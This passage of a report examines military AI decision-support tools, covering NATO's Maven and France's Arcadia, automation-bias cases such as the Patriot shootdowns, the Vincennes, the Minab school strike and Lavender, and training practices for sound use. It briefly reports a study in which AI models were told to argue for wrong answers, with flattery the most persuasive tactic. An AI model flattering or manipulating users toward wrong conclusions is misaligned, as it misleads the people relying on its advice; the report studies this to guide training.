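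In July, the Dutch politician Laurens Dassen proposed ending all use of Palantir within two years. His motion, *Motie van het lid Dassen* (Dassen, 2026), names NATO's Maven. Boswijk advised parliament against the proposal, according to the debate record (Tweede Kamer, *Materieel*). He wanted to stop using Palantir as soon as possible, but pointed out that several NATO countries now used the software.

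### Arcadia

France's alternative to Maven is Arcadia, a command system that combines battlefield data into one picture. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French army staff, asked whether France should adopt Maven "blindly" or look for other solutions. The army had already tried Arcadia in exercises in Romania and France, according to a Defense News report reposted by UNDEF, Argentina's defence university. *NATO drills* (Rommen, 2026) describes plans for an Arcadia trial in a NATO exercise in June 2026.

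Germany is wary of Arcadia for much the same reason that France is wary of Maven. In September 2026, TNW's *Berlin fears France's Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports* described internal German notes seen by Politico. Officials feared replacing dependence on an American company with dependence on French ones, since Arcadia's data and technology come only from French defence suppliers. The European Commission had also decided that Arcadia did not qualify as a defence project of common interest, and France tried and failed to keep €3.3 million in grants.

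Despite their dispute, the two governments' leaders agreed in July to study a shared European system. TNW's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival to Palantir's military* reports that their declaration named Arcadia as a starting point, alongside "comparable German solutions". The dispute is about control, and nobody has published a comparison of how well staff work with Arcadia and with Maven, so we cannot tell from it which tool is better.

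The French company Mistral AI is one of Arcadia's suppliers, and NATO's Maven can run Mistral's models too, so the choice between the two systems is less clearly one between American and French technology than it sounds.

### One common system or several that interoperate?

The strongest practical argument for a common system is that one already exists. Vandier told Politico that Palantir had "no real competitor" able to deliver quickly enough. Officers who move between headquarters would also have only one system to learn, which matters when so many of them lack training. Each country that joins gives the next another reason to join. The Dutch government told its parliament in 2025 that its forces used Palantir's software to work with NATO partners (Tuinman, 2025).

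Supporters of a common system also argue that connecting many different ones is difficult. If all 32 members had their own system and built a separate link for every pair, they would need 496 links (32 × 31 ÷ 2). With one shared standard for exchanging data, each would need only one connection, or 32 in total. Members could get most of this saving by agreeing on a standard, without all using the same product.

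However, a shared product may be more dependable than a shared standard. *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that NATO has no mechanism to enforce AI standards. Countries can sign a standard and then implement it late or differently. People who use the same software follow the same data format without negotiating it, but they can still enter incompatible judgements, as the three coloured districts show.

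With several systems, the alliance would depend less on any one company or government, and each country could keep its most sensitive data at home. The systems could also check one another, as the analyst and the tool did with the boats. If Maven and Arcadia disagreed, staff would know where to look again. This check would catch fewer mistakes if both systems used the same model or satellite images.

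In The Wald Brief's *Can Europe Escape Palantir?*, the French colonel Bruno de San Nicola argues for combining the approaches. He describes Maven and Artemis, a French system separate from Arcadia, as "complementary", with Maven useful now and Artemis offering Europe independence in the long run. In May 2026, Dassen used the interoperability argument in almost the opposite way in another *Motie van het lid Dassen* (Dassen, 2026). He reasoned that European forces work together better with shared systems, so the Dutch should join the others in leaving Palantir.

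Within one headquarters, a common tool seems clearly better, because a planning team cannot easily work from three maps. Governments have good reasons to keep their own systems at home, provided that data can pass between systems with its security labels intact. The burden would fall on officers who move between the headquarters and their national forces. If the Dutch plan stays on schedule and NATO keeps Maven, a Dutch major posted to Brunssum after 2028 would have to learn a system that her own army was abandoning, and she might reasonably question how much effort to put into it.

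## When does ready acceptance become a danger?

Ready acceptance becomes dangerous when a headquarters accepts a tool's advice faster than its people can check it. This can happen even if every officer is careful, because the headquarters sets the pace of work, the number of reviewers and the rules for overriding the tool. But telling officers to trust their tools less is not a safe remedy. In 2003 US air defence units killed three friendly airmen after automated systems misidentified what was in the sky, but in 1988 the crew of a US warship killed 290 people after disregarding correct data.

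### How careful people come to over-rely

Suppose the tool in the evacuation headquarters flags 60 boats an hour, and a proper check of each takes five minutes. Checking them all takes five people. If the headquarters has only three analysts, then however sceptical they are, they can either give each boat three minutes or check 36 properly and pass the other 24 unexamined.

A speed target makes this worse. If the commander wants 60 boats cleared every hour, an analyst who spends ten extra minutes on an odd image looks slow, and nobody counts the mistake she prevented.

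Faster tools also make smaller staffs possible. Kahn and colleagues cite an estimate that the XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven with about 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. In the war against Iran that began in February 2026, US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). If each person worked 12 hours, a staff of 2,000 could spend 24 hours of work on each of 1,000 targets, while a staff of 20 could spend about 14 minutes.

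This comparison exaggerates the loss of checking, because many of the 2,000 would have been doing work that software now does well. The US military has not published how many people reviewed targets in Iran, and planners had prepared many of those targets before the war. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, who thinks that operators had far too little time to review each target and that mistakes were bound to follow.

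Speed also saves lives. The head of US Air Force special operations credited AI with cutting the time needed to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A crew warned of a missile launcher half an hour late might already be dead, so a headquarters that checked everything slowly would also get people killed.

People may also check a tool less carefully when it has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a tool is wrong once in 200 outputs, an analyst who checks 50 a day will usually go several days without finding a mistake, and her chief may reasonably wonder whether the checks are worth the time.

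People may also take more risks when a technology makes them safer. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) describes research in which drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front, but notes that later work found a more complicated relationship between safety measures and risk-taking. A headquarters with an accurate tool could similarly lengthen its target list and use fewer reviewers.

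Extra reviewers help less if each assumes another has done the checking. Christianson and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after faulty sensor readings led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing trusted the software because earlier flight-control systems had been reliable, and the regulator trusted Boeing's certification. The software was not AI, but a military staff could easily make the same mistake with an AI tool that a developer has tested, an analyst has opened and a colonel has briefed.

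Suppose three people review a tool's output, and each catches 70 per cent of its mistakes when they actually look for them. If all three look every time, together they miss only 2.7 per cent (0.3³). If each looks only half the time because the other two are there, each catches 35 per cent and together they miss 27 per cent (0.65³). One person who always looked would miss 30 per cent, so three signatures on every decision would give the headquarters hardly more protection than one careful reviewer.

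### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both of its crew. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have.

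Several other things went wrong. The Tornado's identification transponder probably had a fault, and some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had trained to recognise generic threats and had little practice at spotting false alarms. They had about a minute to decide and followed the rules for self-defence. The board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

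The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited the heavy missile attacks the Army had prepared for. But in this war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, while Iraq fired few missiles. If every unit had observed every sortie, there would have been 2.46 million chances to mistake a friend for an enemy, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three mistakes. As with the boats, if real threats are rare enough, many of a tool's alarms can be false even when the tool is nearly always right.

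Ten days after the Tornado was lost, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre describes how the Army had put Patriot launchers on standby after the first accident to give people more control. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready as a precaution. Nobody had changed the setting that let the system fire automatically, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

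Relying less on the machine would also have carried risks. The Defense Science Board judged that eight of the nine Patriot engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles succeeded and that the ninth probably did. A crew that waited for certainty about every track could have let one of those missiles through.

### The *Vincennes*

The crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* made nearly the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988. During a gun battle with Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf, they concluded that Iran Air Flight 655 was a fighter diving towards them. People in the ship's control room reported that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed. The ship's recordings, which Navy investigators later examined, showed it climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian code.

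The official account differs slightly from that of Kahn and colleagues, who credit the ship's Aegis combat system with identifying the airliner. Aegis tracked the aircraft correctly but could not determine its type, so people had to judge that. The ship's equipment also gave the crew one piece of wrong information. An operator reported a military transponder code, which investigators thought had probably come from another aircraft at the airport Flight 655 had just left.

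"Trust the system" would therefore have been poor advice. An officer who trusted the altitude readings would have held fire, but one who trusted the reported military code had a reason to shoot. The crew needed to know which of the system's readings to believe, a case of what Lee and See call functional specificity.

The investigators suggested that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The large screens in front of him did not show its altitude, so he depended on others to read it out. Someone warned him that it might be a commercial flight, and he raised a hand in acknowledgement.

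The Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification, while the *Vincennes* crew disregarded correct readings. But both crews expected an attack, had minutes or less to decide and feared that waiting would get them killed. A general instruction to trust automation more, or to trust it less, might have helped in one case and done harm in the other. Better displays, practice with false alarms and a working link to another unit could have helped both crews.

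### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media give higher figures. Reporters have described outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Nobody outside the government can therefore say with confidence what part, if any, AI played in the deaths.

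The school stood on the site of a former naval compound, but walls had separated it from the rest of the base since 2015. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that, according to one person familiar with the strike, the building had been identified as a factory and approved as a target. Another person knew of an arms depot target in the same area. A play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

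The US Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of potential targets, and each target has an agency responsible for updating its record. One of the Post's sources thought the agency responsible for this target was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency itself or the intelligence branch of US Central Command, which ran the war. The source also suggested that the number of targets could have overwhelmed the staff. Three people told the newspaper that older targets may not have been vetted again. These statements fit the pattern in which each reviewer assumes that another has checked, but they don't prove it. The source who was unsure which agency was responsible may know less than the people who did the work.

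The New York Times (2026) reported that US officials in March thought new technology was an unlikely cause and human error a more likely one. A former senior defence official also warned the Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved, because the United States had been collecting targets in Iran for decades.

Later reports gave commanders and AI larger roles. Cohen's July CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, describes how senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

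In September, Bloomberg reported on the unpublished internal review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the reported causes as a combination of flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline goes too far, because AI was one of several causes listed and the Pentagon had published no conclusion. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

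Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. In June, TNW reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude played in the strike. According to the New York Times, Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

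The retired general David Petraeus also believes that a person made the final decision. He and Amodei may well be right, but that would not rule out over-reliance. The Patriot crew made the final decision to fire on the Tornado, but based it on a classification they had little means of checking.

If CNN's and Bloomberg's sources are both right, people relied too much on the software when they accepted a recommended target, and too little when they dismissed an alert about the age of the intelligence behind it. Minab would then resemble both of the older cases. But unnamed officials can have reasons to blame the software, the commanders or the analysts, and outsiders cannot check their accounts without records showing when the school entered the database, what Maven displayed, and who saw the alert.

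The US military may also have been slow to learn from the strike while the war continued. After a strike like this one, analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence in detail. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this review by early July, and that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews. A US official said that the independent investigation had replaced the usual review. That investigation had produced an initial report in April. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that publication would wait until after the November elections.

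Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that unchallenged false assumptions were a common cause of civilian deaths before AI. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results of a decision afterwards, whether a person or a machine made it. He is right that a staff cannot calibrate its trust without finding out how often it was wrong, but a check after a strike cannot protect the people that strike has already harmed.

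### Do decision tools reduce judgement to approval?

Some researchers fear that AI decision tools turn their users from decision-makers into passive recipients of a machine's output. Kahn and colleagues attribute versions of this criticism to the international lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, and to Ingvild Bode and Ishmael Bhila, who study military AI. Witnesses similarly told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

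In the evacuation headquarters, an analyst who builds the case that three lorries are missile launchers has to look at the images, compare reports and consider other explanations. If the tool gives her a finished case, she can approve it with one click and has to do extra work only if she disagrees. Her name is on the decision either way. International law requires people to judge whether a target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, so approving the tool's case without making those judgements would be a legal problem as well as a practical one.

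Kahn and colleagues reply that critics often blame the software for what is really human error. They make an exception, drawn from Dorsey and Bo, for procedures that tell operators to carry out the software's recommendations without thinking critically. Both sides accept that an organisation can lead reviewers to approve recommendations without scrutiny, and they disagree mainly about how much the tool itself contributes.

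"Human error" is too narrow a description of the problem, though. If three analysts have to clear 60 boats an hour, the mistakes they miss are a predictable result of the staffing. Calling this human error might suggest that the headquarters should retrain the analysts, when it needs two more of them or a slower queue.

### Lavender

Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza is a good test of both views. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the military had used it to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that a check of several hundred cases had found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. Some described spending about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also described pressure to supply more targets.

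The Israeli military rejected this account. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, say the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

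Commanders' choices could have made a large difference. Suppose a system scores each person, and a commander sets the minimum score for marking someone as a suspected militant. The numbers below are invented.

| Threshold | People marked | Wrongly marked | Time to spend 20 seconds on each | Time to spend 30 minutes on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 6 hours | 500 hours |
| Low | 10,000 | 1,500 (15%) | 56 hours | 5,000 hours |

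The software is identical in both rows, but with the lower threshold it wrongly marks 30 times as many people. Checking everyone properly also becomes much harder. If a headquarters had 50 reviewers who each worked ten hours a day and spent half an hour on every name, they would finish in one day with the high threshold but need ten days with the low one. The rules on how many civilians an attack may kill have a similar effect, because they determine how much harm a mistaken identification can do to people nearby.

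This supports the reply that commanders' rules largely determine the outcome. But it does not refute Abraham's sources, because a commander who accepts a 10 per cent error rate might also accept a 20-second check. If their figures are right and apply to everyone marked, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not militants, though the number marked is not the number attacked. Twenty seconds would be far too short to find those mistakes by examining the intelligence. The officers would have been simply approving names, as the critics fear, because of a superior's choice.

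The software matters too, because it makes such a choice possible. Without it, a staff would have needed many analysts to produce a list of 37,000 names, and some of them would have looked closely at the evidence. The commander also relies on the people who built and tested the system for the error rate at each threshold. If they measured accuracy on the clearest cases, the real error rate near the threshold could be much higher than 10 per cent.

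If Abraham's account is accurate, Lavender moved human judgement up the hierarchy more than it removed it. An officer could reject a name they doubted, but only someone more senior could decide that one wrong name in ten was too many.

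## Which training and organisational practices lead to sound use?

The best-supported practice is to let people use a tool on problems with known answers and tell them straight away whether they were right. Even for this practice, the evidence comes from civilians. General lessons about AI don't reliably stop people from following bad advice, though they may still be worth having. Most organisational remedies, such as appointing an officer to oversee AI or rewriting doctrine, rest on expert opinion.

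### Practice with immediate feedback

The simplest cause of poor use is that people don't know how reliable the tool is. Practice on past cases can address this. If an intelligence officer practises using the tool on boats from last year's operation, and is told after each one what it was carrying, she can learn how often the tool is right and which boats it gets wrong.

The feedback has good experimental support. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Each person then discussed five of them with an AI model instructed to argue for a right or a wrong answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently helpful model persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent. Without that feedback,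 the helpful model persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the wrong one 48 per cent.

Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the models at first, and that feedback worked mainly by reducing their reliance on the bad ones. New users of a planning tool should therefore see some of its failures early. The study also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, so planners might be taught to recheck their reasoning when the tool praises it.

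The conversations lasted no more than five minutes, and every question had a correct answer. A headquarters, by contrast, may never learn what the militia would have done if the ships had come a day earlier. In an exercise, the organisers can supply the answer because they wrote the scenario. In real operations, someone has to check whichever of last month's forecasts can be checked.

### Exercises with planted errors

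Telling people that a tool makes mistakes is not always enough to stop them from relying on it too much. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, and half of the students had an automated aid. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. Yet they followed an average of 3.92 of the six instructions that the gauges contradicted. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to report, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same events.

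The students underestimated the aid's overall accuracy, judging its instructions to be right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent, yet they still followed it when they should not have. Taking the aid away would have been a mistake, though, because students with it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events and those without it to about 84.

Exercises with planted errors let people experience a tool's failures instead of just hearing about them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two approaches in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. During training, some met faults that the alarm system failed to report, while others only heard that this might happen. The first group later overlooked fewer unreported faults. They were no better at rejecting the system's wrong diagnoses, although the experiment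 may have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

The organisers of a staff exercise should plant the kinds of error they want people to catch. An analyst who has seen the tool miss a missile launcher may search more carefully for others it has missed, but still believe the tool when it labels a cement mixer as a launcher.

### General AI education

General courses address ignorance of how AI works. The West Point experiment could not show whether such teaching protects people, because every cadet in it attended the academy. A trial with doctors, summarised by NEJM Clinician, is more discouraging. In the trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme worked on six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had put serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70 per cent of the physicians consulted it, and the group exposed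 to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

This trial had no untrained group either, and untrained physicians might have done worse. But it shows that 20 hours of general training was not enough to protect these doctors, even though they were experts in the subject of the advice.

Armed forces are nevertheless planning a lot of general training. According to Aviation A2Z's *US Air Force launches AI training program for all airmen* (2026), in May 2026 the US Air Force was finishing a course to give all its personnel basic AI literacy but had not announced a start date. The research organisation RAND has proposed "stackable" certificates, short qualifications that people can collect over time within existing military education (Stassis, *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, 2026).

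Certificates could go out of date quickly. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), written by an expert group for the European Defence Agency, says that operators need to know the capabilities and limits of the particular system they use, and to adjust their expectations through training as the system changes. Its example is an armed drone, but the advice applies just as well to planning software. An officer who earned a certificate in 2026 might know what a language model is but not that a recent update made the tool worse at reading maps.

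### Peer coaching and prompt templates

In peer coaching, a colleague who already uses the tool well sits beside a beginner during a real task. This could help users like the Marine Corps students who gave up because they could not get useful answers. The evidence is an observation from an exercise, and it tells us more about the problem than about coaching, because the college did not compare coached students with uncoached ones. A coach can also pass on bad habits, so it would be sensible to choose coaches by how well they accept the tool's good advice and reject its bad advice, which a headquarters can measure, rather than by their enthusiasm.

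A prompt template is a standard request that users fill in. A template for threat assessments might include instructions to name the report behind each claim and give the strongest evidence against the tool's conclusion. Templates save time and help beginners avoid some poor questions, but they don't protect users from a tool that is bad at the task.

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave management consultants a business problem chosen because AI handled it badly. According to MIT Sloan, those who used GPT-4 scored 13 percentage points lower than those working without AI, and those who also received an overview of how to use it scored 24 points lower. Dell'Acqua's explanation was that people "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI. The overview may have made them more confident without making them better at spotting mistakes.

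This was a controlled experiment, but it used civilians and a task at which AI was known to be weak. A template for planners should at least list the questions that the tool answers badly. Someone should also test the template on problems with known answers before everybody copies it. A shared template could also give every planning team the bias towards friendly forces that appeared in the US Army staff college's wargame.

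### Writing down one's own judgement first

*Cognitive forcing* makes users commit to an answer before they see the tool's. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the technique, and *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that it reduced over-reliance in earlier research. In the evacuation headquarters, each planner could write down how they expect the militia to react before opening the tool's forecast. If the planners do this before the colonel speaks, the team can also see what its junior members thought before they were influenced by rank.

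A written first answer gives people something to compare with the tool's advice, but it doesn't show which is right. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments recorded an answer and a confidence rating for every question, yet consistently wrong models still persuaded many of them. Planners also need the time and means to check the tool's advice.

Checking a tool's advice has to be easy enough to be worth doing. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites research in which explanations stopped people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions only if they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Links to the original reports make checking easier in a way that twenty pages on how the model works would not.

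Another idea is *evaluative AI*, in which the tool sets out evidence for and against each option without recommending one. This would suit the comparison of courses of action, since officers would have to weigh the evidence themselves, but it might be too slow for the captain on the night watch.

Teams can schedule these comparisons. For example, they might compare their list of assumptions with the tool's at the end of mission analysis, and their ranking of the options with the tool's before briefing the commander. This keeps them from ignoring the tool altogether as they talk, and from letting its output set the agenda at the start. The support for such checkpoints is the recommendation in War on the Rocks, based on observation of the Marine Corps trial. In the Gap experiment, many pairs required to follow a joint procedure never finished their document, which is a good reason to keep the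 comparisons short.

### Humans as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that soldiers treat opaque AI systems much as a handler treats a combat dog. The handler can't see why the dog acts as it does, but after long experience with it can often sense when it is likely to misbehave. Wood wants future handlers to start working with an AI system while its developers are still training it. They would learn what data it was being trained on, watch it make mistakes, and try to trick or break it. They would also remain responsible for the consequences of using it.

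The proposal would address two causes of poor use by giving users a sense of when the system is likely to fail and making clear who answers for the result. Wood presents it as a sketch and has not tested it. Letting handlers break the system has some indirect support because it is similar to an exercise with planted errors.

It is more doubtful that familiarity alone leads to sound use. A dog handler sees at once when the dog bites the wrong man, but an officer could use a forecasting tool for a year and seldom find out how its forecasts turned out. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, repeated contact without feedback did not teach people which models to believe. The five short conversations in those experiments are very different from a year's work, but more contact will not help much if users still don't learn about the tool's mistakes.

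Wood recognises other differences between dogs and software. A networked AI system can repeat one error across many machines, and soldiers can become too attached to a replaceable device. He cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Staff officers are unlikely to become so attached to a planning tool. Their main difficulty would be that they change posts every few years while the software changes every few weeks. A headquarters could give the handler's job to a civilian who stays longer, and have that person retest the tool after each update.

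Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, propose that people and AI systems should learn from each other. They tested their model in a computer simulation in which equations determined how trust, expertise and workload changed, so the results can't show how real officers would behave. They also cite an experiment in which structured learning with a search-and-rescue robot improved people's understanding of the robot but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. Staff might likewise come to know a tool well without producing better plans.

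### Training a mixed-nation staff

A multinational staff could start by agreeing on what its words and colours mean. Officers from each country would rate the same ten invented districts as green, amber or red, compare their answers and write down the thresholds. The exercise takes an hour and doesn't require teaching generalisations about nationalities. De Martin observed the problem of undefined colours in NATO exercises, but she did not test this remedy.

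Training in how to work with foreign colleagues might also help the right information reach the person using the tool. The NATO ship experiment is weak evidence for this, because the successful team had different orders as well as this training. The experiment also measured only whether people combined their information, and a team that shares every report may still believe a wrong forecast.

In a better test, the tool would rate a road as safe, and organisers would give a report of a roadblock there to a junior officer from a different country than the colonel. They could record whether the officer mentioned the report, whether the colonel understood the objection, and whether the team changed the route. If the team kept the route, organisers would know whether to work on speaking up, language or checking the tool.

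### Rules, records and responsible officers

Training will not help much if the headquarters gives people no time to check the tool's output or punishes them for reporting mistakes. In its 2025 report on decision-support systems, CSET recommends five measures for commanders.

| Measure | Cause of poor use it addresses |
|---|---|
| Set the time, place and context in which people may use a tool | Using it in situations it was not built for |
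| Train operators, with formal examinations for those involved in lethal operations | Ignorance of what the tool can and can't do |
| Certify units regularly and share performance figures with data scientists and analysts | Skills and software that change after the first approval |
| Appoint a responsible AI officer in each unit | Nobody nearby to spread new information and report problems |
| Record system flaws and user mistakes | Repeating the same errors |

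These are expert recommendations, and the last two are based on the accident reporting that the armed forces already do. That is a sensible model, but AI errors can be harder to notice than an aircraft crash, and nobody may ever report a mistake that an analyst and a tool both make.

The responsible AI officer could therefore check a random sample of outputs as well as waiting for reports. If 5 per cent of a tool's summaries contained a serious error, a sample of 50 would include at least one 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If only 1 per cent did, the chance would be about 39 per cent, so the officer would need to keep sampling for several weeks. People will also report more of their own mistakes if their superiors keep these records out of evaluation reports.

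CSET's *Beyond Targeting* recommends that the Pentagon's AI office spread the XVIII Airborne Corps' practice of pairing operators with software engineers, and fund data and evaluation teams at the major US commands. These recommendations are based on observation of exercises and expert judgement. An evaluation team employed by the command would have less reason than a vendor to play down a tool's faults.

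More radical proposals would change the staff itself. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that smaller staffs using AI produce better options faster than large traditional ones. It recommends sustained experimentation, AI-focused education for officers, and ensuring that people can take over if networks fail. The Pentagon's AI office, which has an interest in AI adoption, supported the report. A smaller staff has fewer people to check the AI's output, which could bring back the rushed approvals that training was supposed to prevent.

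### Commanders, time and permission

A commander's example may matter more than any written rule. If a general asks every week what the tool got wrong, analysts learn that it is safe to report errors. Asking only how many people used it encourages them to log in, but not to report problems. This is an inference from the civilian research on social influence and blame, which did not study military commanders.

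Commanders can also give people time to train. A headquarters of 300 people that replaced a third of them each year and gave every newcomer 20 hours of practice with the tool would need 2,000 working hours a year, or about one full-time post. That seems a modest commitment for a system on which the whole headquarters depends, but the training would fall in the weeks when new arrivals are busiest. Offering a course is not enough, since few of the NATO exercise staff De Martin surveyed had taken the one designed for them.

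Accounts from September 2026 suggest that the US military still has much of this work to do. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before its leaders and operators are comfortable with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Permissions matter because an agent allowed only to read a fuel table can do much less harm than one that may also order refuelling. Doctrine could settle who checks an agent's work and who may stop it.

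Canter, who has worked as a staff officer at the Pentagon, writes in *Automating the Action Officer* (2026) that staff officers there do essentially the same work as their predecessors in 1956. They make charts, write papers, give briefings and coordinate between offices. Canter thinks that the necessary software already exists but that shared guidance on which parts of the work to automate is missing. Too little automation would leave the process as slow as before, while too much would weaken officers' critical thinking and make it unclear who was accountable.

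Canter also warns against uneven automation. If four offices can review a paper in an hour with AI and a fifth needs two days without it, the paper still takes two days. The fifth office then comes under pressure to hurry, although it may be the only one reading the paper properly. His essay is an experienced officer's opinion, and it reports no trial of these ideas.

### Should a headquarters make people use the tool?

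Requiring everyone to use a tool gives experience of it to sceptics, who may be the best at finding its faults. When use is voluntary, a headquarters learns mostly about the people who like the tool, as may have happened in the Marine Corps trial.

Voluntary use does not protect people from bad advice either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* focuses on voluntary use, and the physicians in its trial were free to ignore ChatGPT. Most consulted it, and the planted errors worsened their diagnostic reasoning.

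But requiring staff to use a tool easily leads to token use. A planner who has to attach the tool's assessment to every plan can finish the plan first, then run the tool and attach whatever it produces. The headquarters would then record full compliance and might wrongly conclude that the tool had improved its plans.

The best compromise is probably to require staff to use the tool in training but leave its use mostly voluntary in operations. Everyone would learn what the tool can do, and officers could then decide whether it suited the job. An exception would be a task where nobody can check the answer and tests have shown that the tool clearly beats people, such as identifying the boats when no drone is available. There the headquarters could require analysts to look at the tool's answer and give a one-line reason for following or rejecting it. Requiring a reason for only one of these choices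 would push people towards the other.

### An exercise for a planning team

A headquarters can combine several of these practices in a three-day exercise that also measures whether they work. Suppose its planning teams must answer 48 yes-or-no questions about the evacuation, such as whether a road can carry 40 buses an hour. The organisers know every answer and have prepared the tool's advice, so every team sees the same mistakes. The advice is right on 36 questions and wrong on 12.

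1. **Briefing.** The organisers tell everyone that some of the advice is wrong, but not how much or which.
2. **First answer.** Each officer privately writes down an answer, and the team then agrees on one.
3. **Advice.** The team sees the tool's answer, with links to the reports behind it.
4. **Final answer.** The team keeps its answer or changes it, within ten minutes of first seeing the question.
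5. **Training.** The teams get no feedback on the first day. On the second, they work through different questions and learn the correct answer after each one.
6. **Second test.** On the third day, they answer 48 new questions without feedback.

Researchers often ask people for a first answer, give them advice, and then ask for a final answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) explains that comparing the two answers lets researchers measure reliance on the advice. If the organisers randomly assigned half the teams to spend the second day on ordinary lectures about AI, they could also see whether practice with feedback worked better than lectures.

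The planted errors should be realistic and possible to find. For example, the tool might count one fisherman's report twice, rely on an old satellite image or misplace a decimal point. The organisers should also include a few dangers that the tool does not mention, and score them separately, because Bahner and colleagues found that learning to notice missed problems did not help people reject wrong advice.

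The organisers base the main scores only on questions where the tool disagreed with the team's first answer. This follows recent studies that, according to *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), consider whether the user was right as well as whether the AI was. It also avoids the apparent counting problem in the West Point figures.

Suppose three teams each get 32 of the 48 questions right in their first answers, and their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. Each team then has 12 chances to correct a mistake by taking the tool's advice, and eight chances to spoil a right answer by doing so.

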